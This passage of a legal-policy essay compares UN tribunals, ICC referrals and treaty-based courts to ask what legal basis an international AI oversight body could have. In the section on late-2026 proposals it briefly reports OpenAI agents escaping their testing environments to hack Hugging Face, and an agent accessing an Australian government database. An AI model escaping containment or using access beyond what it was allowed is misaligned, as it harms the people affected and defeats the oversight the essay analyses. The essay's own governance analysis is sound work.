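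Sanctions would also be harder to impose on a UN body like the ICTY than on the ICC. The ICTY's employees worked for the UN and relied on its financial system, so a government could hardly have cut off the tribunal's money without disrupting the rest of the organisation. The ICC is easier to isolate because it has its own accounts and contracts.

This protection has limits. In July 2025 the United States used the same executive order to sanction Francesca Albanese, an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council had appointed to report on the Palestinian territories. The UN objected that experts like her have immunity. Albanese was not an employee of a Security Council body, so her case is not an exact precedent, but her UN role did not deter the United States from sanctioning her.

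The United States would also have had less need for sanctions. As a permanent member, it could have vetoed the appointment of a prosecutor it disliked, as Russia was able to obstruct Brammertz's reappointment. It could also have withheld its share of the budget. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon depended on Lebanon and voluntary donors for its money. It ran out of funds and, in June 2021, cancelled a trial about two weeks before it was due to open, without any vote in the Council.

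A Council body would at least not have lost members, because a government can withdraw from one only by leaving the UN. The only state that ever announced it was leaving, Indonesia in 1965, returned the following year. But a state that is still legally bound can refuse to comply. South African police arrested Fulgence Kayishema, one of the last fugitives charged over the Rwandan genocide, in May 2023. Three years later, according to Security Council Report, South Africa still had not sent him to the Mechanism, which had ordered it to do so.

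The comparison is also somewhat artificial, because the ICC angered the United States by pursuing Americans and the leaders of an American ally. The Council would probably never have created a body likely to do this, since the United States could have vetoed it. If all five permanent members want a body at the start, a resolution without an expiry date protects it better than a treaty against one of them later changing its mind, provided that its officials can stay in office and its funding can continue without new Council votes. If a permanent member opposes the body from the start, only a treaty can create it. Before such a body makes its first controversial decision, its founders should arrange banking, software and insurance that the opposing state cannot cut off.

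## Arrangements that combine consent with Council authority

Founders of an AI oversight body can combine a Security Council resolution with a treaty. Since 2000, governments have used such a combination, or an agreement with a single state, as the basis for several courts and cases.

| Arrangement | Source of authority | States with a duty to help | Who pays | People convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
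| Darfur referral, 2005 | Rome Statute and a Council resolution | Sudan and ICC members | ICC members | 1 |
| Libya referral, 2011 | Rome Statute and a Council resolution | Libya and ICC members | ICC members | 0 |
| Special Court for Sierra Leone | Agreement between the UN and Sierra Leone | Sierra Leone | Mostly voluntary donors | 9 |
| Special Tribunal for Lebanon | Council resolution that put an unratified agreement into effect | Lebanon | Lebanon and voluntary donors | 3, all in their absence |
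| Ukraine aggression tribunal | Agreement between Ukraine and the Council of Europe | Ukraine, and states that sign cooperation agreements | Participating states | Not yet open |

The last column leaves out people convicted only of contempt of court.

### How the Council can start or stop an ICC case

Under Article 13(b) of the Rome Statute, the Council can refer a situation to the ICC's prosecutor by a resolution under Chapter VII. A situation is a conflict or crisis, so the Council does not choose the suspects. The court can then act even if the state concerned has not joined it. The Council still needs an Article 39 finding and enough votes, but it does not have to set up a new court.

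Under Article 16, the Council can also block or suspend an investigation or prosecution for a year at a time by passing a Chapter VII resolution. The United States sought such a resolution almost as soon as the court existed, threatening to end the UN mission in Bosnia unless American peacekeepers were shielded from the court. In July 2002 the Council asked the court not to investigate or prosecute peacekeepers from states that had not joined it for a year. The Council renewed the request in 2003, but in 2004 the United States could not find enough votes for another renewal and gave up.

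The Council has never suspended a case against a particular suspect. In 2013 African governments wanted it to suspend the cases against Kenya's president and deputy president, but only seven members voted in favour.

### Darfur

On 31 March 2005 the Council made its first referral to the ICC, concerning Darfur, a region of western Sudan where government forces and allied militias were fighting rebels. Human Rights Watch pointed out that a referral was the only way to give the court jurisdiction, because Sudan was not a member. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *5158th meeting* (2005), eleven members voted in favour and Algeria, Brazil, China and the United States abstained. China objected to a referral without Sudan's consent.

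The United States would have preferred a new tribunal in Africa. Its delegate, Anne Patterson, said it had let Resolution 1593 pass partly because the text protected Americans. Paragraph 6, reproduced in the Sudan Tribune's *Security Council Resolution 1593 (2005)* (2005), covers personnel from states other than Sudan that have not joined the International Criminal Court. Only their own courts may try them for anything they do in operations in Sudan that the Council or the African Union has authorised.

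Paragraph 7 says that the UN will pay none of the costs. The Rome Statute had provided for UN funding of referrals, subject to the General Assembly's approval. Patterson warned that the United States might withhold funding from any organisation that tried to go back on this paragraph.

The clause on cooperation did more damage to the investigation. The Council required only Sudan and the other parties to the conflict to help the court, and urged everyone else to do so. In resolution 827, it had required every state to cooperate with the Yugoslavia tribunal. The ICC's treaty required its members to arrest Darfur suspects, but other governments could receive them without breaking any obligation to the court.

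Even ICC members often failed to make arrests. The judges issued warrants for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and 2010, but he later visited several member states, including Chad, Kenya and South Africa. The judges repeatedly reported such failures to the Council, which took no action. In December 2014 the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, told the Council that she was suspending active investigations in Darfur because it had given her so little support. Sudan's army overthrew al-Bashir in 2019 and detained him, but Sudan has not handed him over to the court.

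The court has convicted one person over Darfur, the militia leader Ali Abd-Al-Rahman. He surrendered in the Central African Republic in 2020. In 2025, twenty years after the referral, the judges found him guilty on 27 counts and sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

The referral did give the court a stronger legal position against a head of state. In 2019 its appeals judges ruled that Jordan should have arrested al-Bashir when he visited in 2017. One of their reasons was that the Council had ordered Sudan to cooperate fully, so Sudan could not use its president's immunity to keep him from the court. The court cannot make this argument against Putin, because no resolution requires Russia to cooperate.

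### Libya and Syria

The Council referred Libya to the ICC on 26 February 2011, less than two weeks after Muammar Gaddafi's government began shooting at protesters. The vote was unanimous and the meeting lasted 45 minutes, according to the United Nations' *In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime* (2011). Five of the fifteen members that voted for the referral did not belong to the ICC. The resolution cited Article 41, which the Tadić judges had relied on, and combined the referral with an arms embargo and asset freezes.

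The Council again exempted other non-member states' personnel from the court's jurisdiction, refused UN funding and required only Libya to cooperate. India, which was not an ICC member, stressed the importance of the exemption. Brazil criticised it but voted for the resolution. Three weeks later the Council authorised military action to protect Libyan civilians, and a NATO-led air campaign followed. The exemption covered American and Qatari aircrews but not British and French ones, because Britain and France had joined the court.

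In June 2011 the ICC's judges issued warrants for Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. The judges left al-Senussi's case to the Libyan courts, which were already handling it, and Libya never surrendered Saif al-Islam. In January 2025 Italy arrested another suspect, Osama Njeem, and flew him home within days. The court did not have a Libyan suspect in custody until December 2025, when Germany handed over Khaled El Hishri. By then Libya's government had itself accepted the court's jurisdiction up to the end of 2027.

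In May 2014 France proposed referring Syria to the International Criminal Court. Thirteen Council members voted in favour, but Russia and China vetoed the resolution. The United States voted for the French draft, which contained the usual exemption and ruled out UN funding. Such concessions can satisfy a permanent member that is worried about its own soldiers, but they offer nothing to one that wants to protect the government under investigation. In 2016 the General Assembly created a body that collects evidence of crimes in Syria for other courts to use but cannot prosecute anyone itself.

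The Security Council's referrals of Darfur and Libya extended the International Criminal Court's reach to states that had not joined it. But the court had difficulty obtaining suspects, as the ICTY had in its early years, and unlike the ICTY it had no claim on UN funds or on the cooperation of every state.

### Whether selective referral harms the court

Several governments feared that the Darfur referral would damage the International Criminal Court. Algeria wanted the African Union to deal with the crimes, and its delegate complained of "double standards" and "two-track justice". The Philippines voted in favour, but its delegate said that paragraph 6 was "killing [the court's] credibility" and questioned whether the Council could limit the court's jurisdiction at all. Brazil supported a referral but abstained because it was unwilling to accept whatever terms were needed to get one.

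The Philippines had a good legal point. Unlike an Article 16 suspension, paragraph 6 has no end date, and the Rome Statute does not provide for a permanent exemption by nationality. The ICC has never charged anyone the clause would protect, so its judges have not had to decide whether it binds them.

Supporters replied that an imperfect referral was better than none. Greece's delegate would have preferred a text without exceptions, but thought it worse to leave the crimes unpunished. Tanzania's delegate, who also had considerable reservations, said that waiting for a better text would not serve the people of Darfur.

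The supporters were probably right about Darfur. Paragraph 6 protected foreign peacekeepers, whom hardly anyone suspected of the crimes under investigation, and without it the United States might well have vetoed the resolution. The Council's choice of which countries to refer is more unfair. Russia and China vetoed the referral of Syria, while no permanent member vetoed the referrals of Sudan and Libya. Removing paragraph 6 from the Darfur resolution would not have changed that.

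Resentment of this selectivity also weakened cooperation with the Court. In July 2009 the African Union told its members not to help arrest al-Bashir, after the Council had failed to act on its request for an Article 16 suspension. Some of those governments would probably have let him visit anyway, but the decision gave them a common African position to cite. A treaty's drafters could reduce the problem by requiring the Council to refer a situation without exemptions or not at all, but some referrals would then fail.

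### Sierra Leone: an agreement with the state concerned

In June 2000 Sierra Leone's president, Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, asked the UN to help try rebel leaders for crimes in the country's civil war. The Council asked the Secretary-General to negotiate an agreement with Kabbah's government rather than create a third ad hoc tribunal itself. The UN and the government signed the agreement in January 2002. The Special Court for Sierra Leone sat in Freetown and tried those who bore "the greatest responsibility" for crimes since November 1996. The Secretary-General appointed most of the judges and the government the rest.

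Kabbah's consent removed the main objection in Tadić, that the Council had imposed a court without a treaty. In 2004 Morris Kallon, a rebel commander, and other defendants challenged the consent instead. They argued that the new court altered the judicial system laid down in Sierra Leone's constitution, which the government could not do without a referendum. The judges replied that the court had been created by an international agreement and was not part of the national judiciary, so the constitution's rules on national courts did not apply. They also rejected a claim by another defendant, Moinina Fofana, that the UN had unlawfully delegated its powers to the court.

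The general law of treaties supports the result on the constitutional point. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can escape a treaty because it did not follow its own procedures only if the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Founders who rely on one government's consent should still check the country's constitution first, because a government that breaks its own law gives its successors a reason to stop cooperating.

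The agreement that set up the Special Court bound Sierra Leone but not its neighbours. In June 2003 the prosecutor announced charges against Liberia's president, Charles Taylor, while he was in Ghana for peace talks, and Ghana let him fly home. Taylor resigned that August and lived in Nigeria until it handed him over in 2006. The court wanted to try him in The Hague because it feared unrest in West Africa. The Dutch government asked for a Security Council resolution first, and the Council adopted one under Chapter VII. The judges convicted Taylor in 2012 and sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

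The Special Court for Sierra Leone convicted nine people before it closed in 2013, a good record for a small institution. It worked well where Sierra Leone's cooperation was enough, but it needed other governments to hand over its most important defendant, Charles Taylor. UN members were also never required to fund it, as they were the ICTY.

### Lebanon: an agreement that the Council brought into force

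The UN tried the same method after a bomb killed Rafik Hariri and 21 other people in Beirut in February 2005. Lebanon's government asked for an international tribunal, negotiated an agreement with the UN and signed it in early 2007. Parliament had to approve the agreement, but its speaker, Nabih Berri, an ally of the armed movement Hezbollah, refused to call a vote. He regarded the cabinet as illegitimate because its Shia ministers had resigned. In May the prime minister, Fouad Siniora, asked the Council to step in.

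In resolution 1757, of 30 May 2007, the Council decided under Chapter VII that the agreement between the UN and Lebanon to create the Special Tribunal for Lebanon would take effect on 10 June unless Lebanon completed its own approval procedures first. Lebanon did not, and the agreement's provisions took effect. Some of the five Council members that abstained objected that the Council was bypassing Lebanon's constitution. The tribunal's trial judges later held that the resolution was the tribunal's legal basis, so the Council had not forced Lebanon into a treaty. Its appeals judges declined to review the resolution.

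The Council's resolution bypassed the stalled ratification, and the government's signature gave the resolution more support in Lebanon than an order from the Council alone would have had. But those who had blocked the ratification vote still opposed the tribunal. Hezbollah and its allies brought down the government in January 2011, days before the prosecutor filed the first charges, and Hezbollah's leader vowed that nobody would ever arrest the suspects.

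The Special Tribunal for Lebanon tried Salim Ayyash and his co-defendants in their absence. It convicted three men, one in 2020 and two on appeal in 2022, and closed at the end of 2023. The Security Council had required only Lebanon to cooperate, so Syria and Iran had no obligation to hand over a suspect who crossed their borders. The Council had also left Lebanon to pay 49 per cent of the costs and donors to pay the rest, which contributed to the tribunal's later shortage of money.

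### Ukraine: a tribunal without the Council

Ukraine's supporters wanted to try Russian leaders for aggression, the crime of launching an unlawful war. The ICC cannot try that crime in this case without a Security Council referral, which Russia would veto. Russia could also veto any other arrangement that needed the Council's approval. Some lawyers proposed an agreement between Ukraine and the UN, on the Sierra Leone model, backed by the General Assembly rather than the Security Council. Governments chose instead to work through the Council of Europe, a 46-state human-rights organisation separate from the UN and the European Union.

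Ukraine and the Council of Europe signed the agreement founding the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine on 25 June 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *Frequently asked questions Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* (2026), the tribunal's jurisdiction rests on Ukraine's own power to try crimes committed on its territory. A second agreement sets up a committee of participating states to elect the judges and prosecutor and pay for the tribunal. On 15 May 2026, 36 states and the European Union adopted it and announced that they intended to join.

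The tribunal is not yet operating. Under the decision adopted at the Council of Europe's *135th Session of the Committee of Ministers* (2026), the second agreement can enter into force only when more than 16 participants have completed their procedures, they consider the budget acceptable, and the major contributors agree. Ukraine's parliament approved joining on 25 November, making Ukraine the tenth state to ratify, according to the news channel 24 Kanal (2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law three days later.

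The Ukrainian news agency УНН's *До запуску Спецтрибуналу за агресію рф бракує 6 ратифікацій* (2026) reported that at least six more ratifications were needed. If ten states have ratified, the wording of the May decision requires at least seven more. VolynPost (2026) reported that the Netherlands agreed in July to host the full tribunal.

Russia cannot veto the tribunal, but the tribunal's major contributors have a say over its start, and any one of them can block its later expansion from an initial phase into a full court. States outside the arrangement have no duty to arrest anyone unless they sign a cooperation agreement.

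The tribunal's founders also accepted a limit that the ICC's judges had rejected. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (2026) explains that, under Article 23(5) of the tribunal's statute, a judge cannot confirm charges against a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister until that person leaves office or Russia waives the immunity. In the meantime, the prosecutor can investigate Putin and publish the allegations. The limit makes legal sense because the tribunal gets its jurisdiction from Ukraine, whose own courts would have to respect the same immunity, but it also protects the people most responsible for deciding to invade.

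Other senior officials can face trial sooner, in their absence if necessary, with a right to a retrial if they later appear. An amnesty in a peace agreement would not prevent prosecution.

Every state that adopted the May agreement is European except Australia and Costa Rica. In October a senior Council of Europe official, Gianluca Esposito, urged countries elsewhere to join and said that the tribunal's international legitimacy would depend on broad and varied participation, according to the Center for Journalist Investigations (2026). *What Made the Extraordinary African Chambers Work?* (Arinze-Onyia, 2026) compares the tribunal with the court that Senegal and the African Union created to try Chad's former president Hissène Habré. That court convicted him in 2016, but he had been out of power for 25 years and was living in Senegal, where the police could arrest him.

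## Choosing the legal basis of an AI oversight body

No international body has the power to inspect or restrain AI developers. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed several, but most of the governments' proposals do not yet have a legal form.

### The proposals of late 2026

On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possible loss of human control over them. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that France called the meeting. France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry, which would bring it within the Council's remit.

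The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, also spoke. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and for ways to verify what advanced models can do. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for licensing frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

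The United States opposed all of this. Its delegate, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" that week (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme' as Amodei and Altman head*). Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). If these positions hold, the United States would very probably veto a resolution creating an oversight body, and Russia might too.

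The UN has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. The General Assembly created it by resolution, so it can study AI and publish its findings, but it cannot compel a company to give it access. In September the panel described how AI agents built by OpenAI had broken out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

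The Center on International Cooperation also reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Two governments can make such a deal quickly, but it binds no one else.

Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement did not mention a treaty, and the G20 cannot bind its members, so the compact would be a political promise unless governments later wrote it into a treaty. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek news item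 relaying a Politico report, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, so the independent checks might for a time have no legal force even in Britain.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until it can be made safe. Their treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and would require approval for runs above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100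 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The researchers accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

Other proposals are milder. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, published the same year, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whether each state regulates its developers properly, instead of inspecting the developers itself.

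Morocco has made one of the few suggestions that would use the Security Council's own powers. In September 2025, it proposed that the Council consider a measure on AI in the hands of terrorists and other non-state actors, similar to resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction, according to Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026).

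### Whether AI development could be a threat to the peace

Any binding resolution would have to begin with an Article 39 finding, the first step in the Tadić judges' reasoning. The Council has found threats to the peace that no army caused, as in resolution 2177 of September 2014, where it determined that the extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. It could make the same finding about an AI system that helps terrorists make a biological weapon, or one that breaks into other countries' power grids.

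A threat always concerns harm that has not happened yet, so the Council could make such a finding even though the worst dangers of AI are predictions. A government that disliked the finding could object that Article 39 refers to the "existence" of a threat, but the Council called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat in 2004, when no terrorist group had a nuclear bomb. Some AI incidents have also already happened. On the day of the September meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

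The Security Council would be following its normal practice if it found, under Article 39 of the UN Charter, that one incident or one state's secret programme threatened the peace. But if it found that frontier AI development in general did so, it would be condemning the lawful business of companies whose governments support them. Brazil has warned against treating AI too much as a security matter, and Russia has questioned whether AI as a broad theme falls within the Council's mandate. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes the meaning of Article 39 for AI as underdeveloped.

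This disagreement would weaken a broad finding legally as well as politically, because the appeals judges in Tadić relied on how UN members in general understood a threat to the peace. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. That shows concern, but a government can worry about AI without thinking the Council should take charge of it.

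The Council has done little on technology. Security Council Report describes an October 2024 statement on the effects of scientific developments as the Council's first product specifically about technology and peace. Early drafts apparently encouraged the Secretary-General to report on scientific advances and referred to expert advice for the Council, but members removed both passages. Governments that could not agree to hear from experts regularly are far from agreeing to send inspectors.

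### Resolutions 1373 and 1540 as precedents

The Council has several times imposed general rules on all states in response to a danger not confined to one country, notably in resolutions 1373 and 1540. Resolution 1373, adopted on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the terrorist attacks on the United States, required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and refuse them shelter. Some of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. The resolution bound all states to them immediately, whereas ratification would have taken years.

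In resolution 1540, of April 2004, the Security Council barred states from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also required states to pass laws against such activity and to control related materials. The vote was unanimous, and the duties have no end date.

Critics call this legislation and deny that the Council may do it. Matthew Happold argued in 2003 that resolution 1373 exceeded the Council's powers, because the Charter lets it respond to particular situations but not lay down general rules. Pakistan, a Council member in 2004, objected that the Council could not legislate for the world but still voted for resolution 1540. Another objection is that Council legislation is unfair, because any state can refuse to join a treaty, but only the five permanent members can be sure of blocking a Council rule they dislike.

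Article 39 of the Charter offers limited support for Happold's view, since it refers to "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from one place. In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), Stefan Talmon accepted that the Council could make general rules, but only where peace required them and UN members broadly supported them. Most states later reported to the Council on how they were carrying out both resolutions, which suggests that they accepted the duties. The counter-terrorism system built on resolution 1373 was still operating 25 years later, but the Council's talks on a new terrorism statement in September 2026 were reportedly tense, partly over the statement's wording on new technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

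The two resolutions are therefore reasonable precedents for imposing general duties on states, but weak ones for an AI oversight body. The Council set up committees of its own members to review states' reports about themselves, but neither resolution created inspectors with a right to enter a state's territory. Both resolutions also drew on prohibitions that most governments already accepted, whereas governments have no comparable agreement that training a powerful AI model is wrong.

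Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor would cause another problem, because it covers only people and organisations that act without the lawful authority of any state. A company that trains a model with its government's permission would fall outside it. A resolution copied from 1540 could require every state to stop terrorists from stealing or buying dangerous models, which is roughly what Morocco suggested, but it would not cover the leading developers.

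### Why inspectors are easier to justify than judges

Once the Council has found a threat, it needs a measure that fits Article 41. An embargo on AI chips would fit easily, because interrupting trade is one of the article's examples. The article also lists "other means of communication", which some lawyers read as covering digital networks.

Article 41 does not list an inspectorate among the measures the Council may take, but the Council was able to create a court, which is not listed either. Van der Vyver's objection to punishing individuals does not apply to inspectors, because they do not punish anyone. A close precedent is resolution 687 of 1991, in which the Council created a commission to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes and oversee the destruction of banned weapons. However, Iraq had just lost a war and had accepted the terms, so the case does not show that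 the Council could impose permanent inspections on states that had done nothing wrong. A worldwide licensing authority would be even further from anything the Council has done under Article 41.

The judges in Tadić also had to explain how the Council could create a court when it had no judicial power. An AI inspectorate would mostly avoid this problem because Article 34 already lets the Council investigate any dispute or situation that might endanger peace. The Council has no power to license companies, so the founders of a licensing authority would have to rely on the Tadić argument that a body can be a tool for restoring peace.

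The body would be lawful even if it failed, but a permanent one might outlast the threat that justified it. Nzirorera made this argument against the Rwanda tribunal, and the appeals judges never answered it. A state could later argue that researchers had learned to control advanced AI, so the inspectors no longer had a legal basis. The Council could reduce this risk by reviewing every few years whether the threat remained, provided that the body continued unless the Council decided to end it.

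The requirement that a court be "established by law" protects people who face criminal charges, so it would not apply to inspectors. A body that could fine a company or close its data centre would still need a fair procedure, or courts might refuse to enforce its decisions, as the European Court of Justice did in *Kadi*, a case about the Security Council's terrorism sanctions. The Council responded to this problem in 2009 by creating an ombudsperson to examine people's requests to be removed from the sanctions list. An AI body could have an independent review panel from the start.

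State sovereignty would be an obstacle only if the resolution were badly drafted. The rule against intervening in domestic matters in Article 2(7) of the UN Charter exempts only enforcement measures under Chapter VII, so if the resolution merely recommended inspections, a government could still call its laboratories a domestic matter.

On this analysis, the Security Council could lawfully send inspectors to deal with a particular danger, but its power to regulate every frontier AI developer indefinitely is much more doubtful.

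### Three cases

The choice depends on what the body is for, as three imagined cases show.

| Case | Best legal basis | Main weakness | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permanent body for all frontier developers | A treaty that includes the United States and China | Either can refuse to join, or leave | A need to bind states outside the treaty |
| One non-permanent member's secret programme | A Chapter VII resolution | An ally's veto, or a refusal to admit inspectors | The state already belonging to an AI treaty |
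| One serious incident | Consent of the states involved, backed by a resolution | The evidence may disappear first | A refusal by the state that has the evidence |

### A permanent body for all frontier developers

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has the most advanced models and China is about seven months behind. A body that left out either country would restrain its members but not their strongest competitor. A Security Council resolution would legally bind both countries, but either could veto it, so it needs the same two governments to agree as a treaty does. It also needs Russia, Britain and France not to veto it.

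If the United States and China did agree, a treaty would serve them better than a Security Council resolution. They would not have to declare their own AI industries a threat to the peace. Their negotiators could set detailed technical limits and decide how inspectors would protect commercial and military secrets. Ratifying the treaty would also usually involve passing national laws that courts could enforce against companies.

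The resolution's advantage is speed, which matters more for AI than it did for the ICC. The Rome Statute entered into force four years after states adopted it, and an AI treaty's technical limits could be badly out of date after that long. Treaties can take effect sooner when the strongest states want them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Governments could also apply an AI treaty provisionally while waiting for ratifications, though an American president might struggle to impose limits on companies before Congress had acted.

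The body's cost would depend heavily on how many sites it had to watch. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100 chips, equipment worth only about $500,000 in 2025, so inspectors would have to cover far more than a few giant data centres. They want to move scattered chips into monitored facilities, which would make inspection cheaper but burden universities and smaller companies. A treaty body could collect its own money, whereas a body created by the Security Council would depend on the UN, to which the United States owes billions of dollars.

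A Security Council resolution is harder to leave than a treaty, because a state can withdraw from it only by leaving the UN. The veto reduces this advantage for an AI oversight body, since the United States or China could stop admitting inspectors and then veto any penalty for doing so. The body would still exist in law, but it could not inspect one of the two countries it most needed to inspect.

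The answer would change if developers began moving to countries outside the treaty. The United States and China could then keep their treaty and ask the Council for something like resolution 1540, requiring every state to prevent unlicensed frontier training on its territory. Other governments would probably resent rules that two rivals had written for their own convenience, so the two would need to offer some benefit in return, such as access to AI services.

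If the United States refused to join, other governments could still create a smaller body by treaty. It could inspect data centres on its members' territory, including American-owned ones, and set conditions for selling models there. However, it could not see what American companies were doing in the United States.

### One state's secret programme

Suppose intelligence agencies discover a hidden data centre where a government without a Security Council veto is training a system that could design biological weapons. That government would not ratify a treaty that exposed it to scrutiny. The Council faced the same difficulty in 1993, when it used a Chapter VII resolution to create the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and a Chapter VII resolution is again the natural choice.

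The legal case would be fairly strong, because the finding would concern one identifiable danger and the measures could follow the Iraqi precedent. The resolution could also require every state to stop supplying chips, which no treaty could do. Such an embargo might matter more than the inspections, since few companies can make the most advanced chips.

Iraq shows what could go wrong afterwards. The inspectors destroyed large stocks of weapons, but the government repeatedly obstructed them. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and no inspectors returned for almost four years. Reports that the United States had used the inspections for spying had also damaged their reputation. AI inspectors would attract the same suspicion with more reason, because copying a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) amounts to stealing the model.

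Funding could also be a problem. Iraqi oil revenue paid for much of the inspectors' later work in Iraq, but few target states would have a comparable income that the Council could control. To make the oversight body last, the Council should not give its mandate an expiry date. Russia was able to close the panel monitoring North Korea because that panel needed regular renewal.

The answer changes if a permanent member protects the state concerned, as Russia protected Syria. Other governments could then restrict exports and impose their own sanctions without a resolution or a new treaty. But they could not authorise force among themselves, because the Charter forbids it except in self-defence or with the Council's approval, and under Article 103 the Charter prevails over other treaties. The plan by Scher and colleagues includes disrupting superintelligence projects "if needed", and these rules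 limit how that could be done. Cutting off chips would normally be lawful, but bombing a data centre in a state outside the treaty would be very hard to justify as self-defence before that state had attacked anyone.

The Council would also have an easier task if the state had already joined an AI treaty. In February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council over its nuclear activities. In July the Council turned its earlier demand that Iran stop enriching uranium into a binding one, and in December it imposed sanctions. Iran's treaty obligations gave the Council a standard to apply. Without an AI treaty, the permanent members would have to explain why another government's programme threatened the peace when their own did not. The law does not require them to treat similar cases the same way, but elected members might withhold their votes.

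### An investigation after one serious incident

In the third case, an AI agent built by a company in one country shuts down hospitals in another. Investigators would need the hospitals' records, the company's logs, the model and the details of its training, so at least two governments would have to give them access.

The quickest lawful route is for both governments to consent and for the Council to give the investigators a short mandate. The Council took this approach after the assassination of Rafik Hariri, creating an international commission of inquiry in April 2005 with Lebanon's agreement. When Syria did not cooperate fully, the Council used Chapter VII that October to require it to. Starting with consent saved time and limited compulsion to Syria.

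States also accept investigations more readily than courts. Four days after the destruction of flight MH17, the Council unanimously demanded access to the crash site and supported an international investigation. Russia voted for that resolution but vetoed the proposed tribunal a year later. Its vote for the resolution did not commit it to accepting the investigators' conclusions, and it rejected them.

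If the developer's government refused to cooperate and had a veto, the options would be poor. In theory the Council could order an investigation under Article 34. Because that article is in Chapter VI, a party to a dispute must abstain, so the United States, for example, could not veto an inquiry into its own dispute with Australia. But members have seldom observed this rule, and a government can deny that there is a dispute. It is also unclear whether Article 34 alone obliges a state to admit investigators. The General Assembly could create a body to collect evidence, as it did for Syria, but that body would have to rely on what other governments and witnesses supplied.

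An investigation costs less than a permanent inspectorate, and a fixed term suits it if the term is long enough. In 2015 the Security Council created a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in late 2017, around the time it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack. A mandate that lasts until the final report would prevent a permanent member from ending an investigation early by vetoing its renewal.

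Delay is the greater danger, because a company can overwrite its logs or retrain a model within days, even without meaning to hide anything. Bengio asked the Council in September for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted rapid reporting. Governments could add a duty to preserve evidence and a list of experts ready to travel. None of this requires a new institution. But if serious incidents became frequent, negotiating a mandate for each one would become as tiresome as setting up ad hoc tribunals did, and a permanent treaty body would make more sense.

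### Clauses an AI treaty would need

The ICC's history suggests several clauses for the permanent body in the first case, and older arms treaties help with the details.

The drafters must first decide whose ratification brings the treaty into force. The Rome Statute required any 60 states, which let the court open without the United States, Russia or China. That rule would be a mistake for an AI oversight body, which cannot work without the United States and China. Requiring too many particular states is also risky. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs 44 named states to ratify it and has never entered into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 others. An AI treaty could similarly require the United States, China and a modest number of other states. A preparatory commission could hire and train inspectors before the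 treaty enters into force. The Yugoslavia tribunal lost its first year partly because nobody had done such work.

A second clause should define the body's powers over activity by non-members. The treaty cannot impose duties on a state that stays out, but it can cover everyone who operates on its members' territory, as the Rome Statute does. The clause should state that this includes data centres owned by companies from non-member states. Members could also sell chips only to buyers who accept monitoring, wherever they are. Trager and colleagues propose restricting trade with countries that fail certification. Scher and colleagues encourage members to help detect dangerous projects in non-member countries.

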